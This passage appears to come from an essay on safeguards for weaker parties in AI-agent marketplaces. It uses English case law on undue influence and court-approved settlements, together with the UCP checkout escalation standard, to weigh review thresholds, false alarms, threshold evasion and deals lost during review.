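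The bank treated the loan as joint borrowing and didn't follow the *Etridge* steps. After the relationship ended, she was left without savings in a heavily mortgaged house, and the loan terms didn't allow her to live there. The trial judge found that she had entered into the transactions under Bishop's undue influence.

The lower courts considered the loan as a whole and decided that its purposes were mainly joint, so the bank did not have to take the steps. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a bank must take them whenever more than a trivial part of a joint loan pays off one partner's debts.

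The court's reasoning is useful for anyone designing a protocol. Because the response costs little and is always the same, carefully grading the risk first would add little. Bank staff can apply a simple test without judging a couple's relationship, and a more flexible test would lead to more disputes. But the court didn't extend the steps to every joint loan, because most couples borrow without any abuse and making them all pay for advice would be out of proportion to the risk.

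A marketplace could likewise use the formula *egV* − *c* to set one rule for a whole class of deals, instead of recalculating it for each deal. For example, it might require review of every contract above $10,000 between a consumer and a company's agent. This would review some deals where the consumer needs no help and miss some where the consumer does, but everyone would know in advance when the rule applied, and nobody could avoid it by manipulating a rating.

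### Approval by a court

A court can offer stronger protection than an adviser because it can reject the deal. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Part 21* makes a settlement invalid without the court's approval when the claim is by or against a child or an adult who lacks the mental capacity to conduct a case. A litigation friend, often a parent, usually acts for that person and must have no conflicting interest. The court must receive the proposed terms, any relevant medical and financial evidence and, except in very clear cases, a legal opinion on whether the settlement is a good one.

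In *Revill v Damiani* (2017), the High Court says one purpose of this rule is to protect people from "any lack of skill on the part of their legal advisers". This closely parallels protecting someone from the mistakes of a weak AI agent, because the person already has a representative and the court checks that representative's work.

The need for approval can improve a deal before a judge sees it. Joseph Revill suffered a severe brain injury in a road accident, and the two sides met in February 2017 to settle his claim. His barrister warned that the settlement would be hard to recommend to the court if the official discount rate, which courts use to convert future losses into a lump sum, fell before the hearing. The two sides therefore agreed to recalculate his compensation if that happened. A reviewer who sees only the price and is asked to approve it is unlikely to have the same effect.

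A defendant can pay a child without seeking court approval, but Ashton explains in *Does the court approve?* that the payment isn't binding if the child later wants more. The Law Gazette reports that a settlement is also invalid if an adult lacked capacity, even if nobody on either side knew.

A marketplace could let the weaker side reopen any deal that should have gone to review but didn't, which would give the stronger side a reason to report a large gap. The law often lets minors cancel contracts in a similar way, but age is much easier to prove than a difference in bargaining skill. Businesses also couldn't rely on their contracts if a later rating of each side's skill might undo them. The right to reopen would work better if it depended on something easy to check, such as the value of the contract.

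### What escalation means at an online checkout

Some AI shopping agents already have a procedure for passing decisions to people. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard that Shopify developed with Google, lets agents buy from online shops. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the seller sets the status to "requires_escalation" when it needs something from the buyer that the agent can't provide through the interface, such as a choice of delivery time. The seller also uses this status when the order is complete but a policy or regulation requires the buyer's approval. The specification's example is extra verification for orders over $500.

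Neither situation depends on whether the price is fair or the seller's agent is stronger. Shopify uses "capability gap" to mean a task that the agent can't complete, not a weakness in bargaining. The handoff is meant to save the sale, or in Shopify's words, "No transaction is ever left behind."

Adding an unfair price to the list of triggers would not be enough, because a seller with the stronger agent has little reason to escalate a deal that favours it. The handoff also takes the buyer to the seller's own checkout page, so no independent person examines the terms.

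UCP does give buyers some protection. The buyer has to review and place each order on a screen that the agent doesn't control, unless the checkout supports an extension called AP2 Mandates. Such a screen would have shown the phone buyer that his agent was about to go over his budget, but it wouldn't have shown the folding bike's seller that a better agent could have got more.

A marketplace that used the A2A or MCP standards would also have to add its own test for an unfair or much stronger counterpart. Some companies may already run one privately. The buyer's platform is a good place to run it, because under UCP the platform sends the final instruction that places an order. Before sending that instruction, the platform could compare the price with recent sales or ask the marketplace whether the gap in ratings is too large. It could then refer doubtful deals to an independent reviewer before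 placing the order.

This is a proposal, not an existing feature of UCP. The escalation of stalled talks that Liang and Xu recommend is untested too.

### False alarms and empty reviews

A test for large gaps will also flag some deals that need no help. Suppose one side is badly outclassed in 50 of every 1,000 deals, and the test catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 45 real cases and 95 false ones. At $200 each, the 140 reviews cost $28,000, or about $622 per real case. If the outclassed side loses 10% of the deal's value and a review recovers half of that, the reviews pay for themselves only when deals are worth more than about $12,400. Without false alarms, the threshold would be $4,000.

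The party that decides when to require a review may not be the one that pays for it. The Supreme Court's judgment quotes the legal scholar Eleanor Rowan, who writes that many banks require independent advice even for commercial guarantors, whom the *Etridge* rules don't cover. The requirement protects the bank, but the borrowers generally pay for the advice. A marketplace would have more reason to avoid false alarms if it paid for the reviews itself.

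False alarms can also make reviewers careless. Someone who finds nothing wrong with two thirds of the deals they see may start to approve the rest out of habit. A marketplace could check for this by including some deals it knows are bad. If a reviewer caught only 20% of the loss on real cases instead of half, a $200 review would pay for itself only on deals above $10,000, even without false alarms.

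A token review can leave the weaker side worse off than no review. The solicitor's confirmation in the *Etridge* procedure is meant to stop the wife from disputing the deal later. If the solicitor signs the form without explaining anything, the wife may lose her defence against the bank and learn nothing about the deal. She might still be able to sue the solicitor, which is one reason why the rule that advisers on employment settlements must be insured is valuable. Someone should likewise be liable for the loss when an AI reviewer approves a bad deal.

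### Deals designed to avoid the threshold

Any threshold for review gives the stronger side a reason to stay below it. If contracts above $10,000 need review, a supplier can divide a $50,000 contract into six contracts of about $8,333. If the gap costs the buyer 10%, the buyer will still lose $5,000 in total, but none of the contracts will be reviewed.

Adding up all the deals between the same two parties over a year would prevent the simplest version of this. The supplier could then use several subsidiaries, so the protocol would also need information on which companies belong to the same group. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* addresses a similar problem by excluding advisers who work for the employer or an "associated employer".

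A stronger party can also hide a bad term inside a larger deal. Under the lower courts' approach in Waller-Edwards, the bank could ignore £39,500 of one partner's debts because the rest of the loan appeared to be joint. The Supreme Court's approach makes this harder, because part of a loan can trigger the safeguard by itself. A protocol could similarly check both the total value of linked deals and any unusual obligation within each one.

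Reviewing a small random sample of deals below the threshold would help detect new ways of evading it. If many contracts were for $9,900 and few were for $10,100, the marketplace would have good reason to investigate.

### Deals lost during a review

Revill's case shows how a safeguard can cause someone to lose a deal. The two sides signed their agreement on 24 February 2017. Three days later, the government cut the discount rate from 2.5% to −0.75%, which increased the value of future losses. For example, a loss of £10,000 at the end of each year for 40 years is worth about £251,000 at the old rate and £469,000 at the new one. The agreement required the defendant to pay the higher amount, but he withdrew in March, before the court had approved it.

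The High Court ruled that he was entitled to do so, because either side can withdraw until the court approves a settlement. A claimant with full mental capacity could have held him to the agreement. The judge set an early trial date, and within a week the two sides had reached another settlement.

In English family courts, by contrast, an agreement that needs the court's approval can bind both sides while they wait for the decision. The judge in Revill's case considered both approaches reasonable. Freedom to withdraw can also help the protected person, for instance if they become worried about a settlement and need time to be reassured.

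The High Court case *Wormald v Ahmed* (2021) shows the risk of holding the other side to a deal. Lyndonne Wormald had suffered a serious brain injury, and on 18 September 2020 his solicitors accepted an offer of £2 million, much of it for his future care. He died later that day. The defendant's solicitors estimated the claim was now worth only about £300,000 and tried to withdraw the offer.

The offer had been made under a formal procedure called Part 36. St Philips' *Part 36 Offers*, a commentary from a barristers' chambers, explains that once the other side has accepted such an offer, a notice of withdrawal isn't valid in itself, and the court decides whether to give effect to it or approve the settlement. Neither side can withdraw on its own while the court reviews the settlement, but the court can take account of a major change in circumstances.

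A marketplace could bind the stronger side for a short period, such as 48 hours, while leaving the weaker side free to withdraw. If the period were much longer, the weaker side could wait to see whether prices moved in its favour, and the stronger side would probably demand better terms in return for that risk.

The stronger side might also avoid reviews by dealing with someone else. Suppose the bicycle seller would get 63 without a review and 75 with one, but 30% of buyers would leave because of the delay. Her expected gain would still rise from 3 to 10.50. If she would get 75 without a review and 80 with one, her expected gain would fall from 15 to 14. A wide gap can therefore justify a delay that would harm someone who bargains reasonably well.

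Some people can't wait even when the gap is wide. A seller who needs cash for today's rent may reasonably prefer 63 now to a chance of 75 in two days. But if she can waive the review, a skilled buyer will make the waiver a condition of the sale. The protocol could instead let the sale go through at once, review it afterwards and give her a few days to claim the difference. Some buyers would still walk away because they wouldn't know the final price until those days had passed, but if the buyer agreed, she would have the money for her rent.
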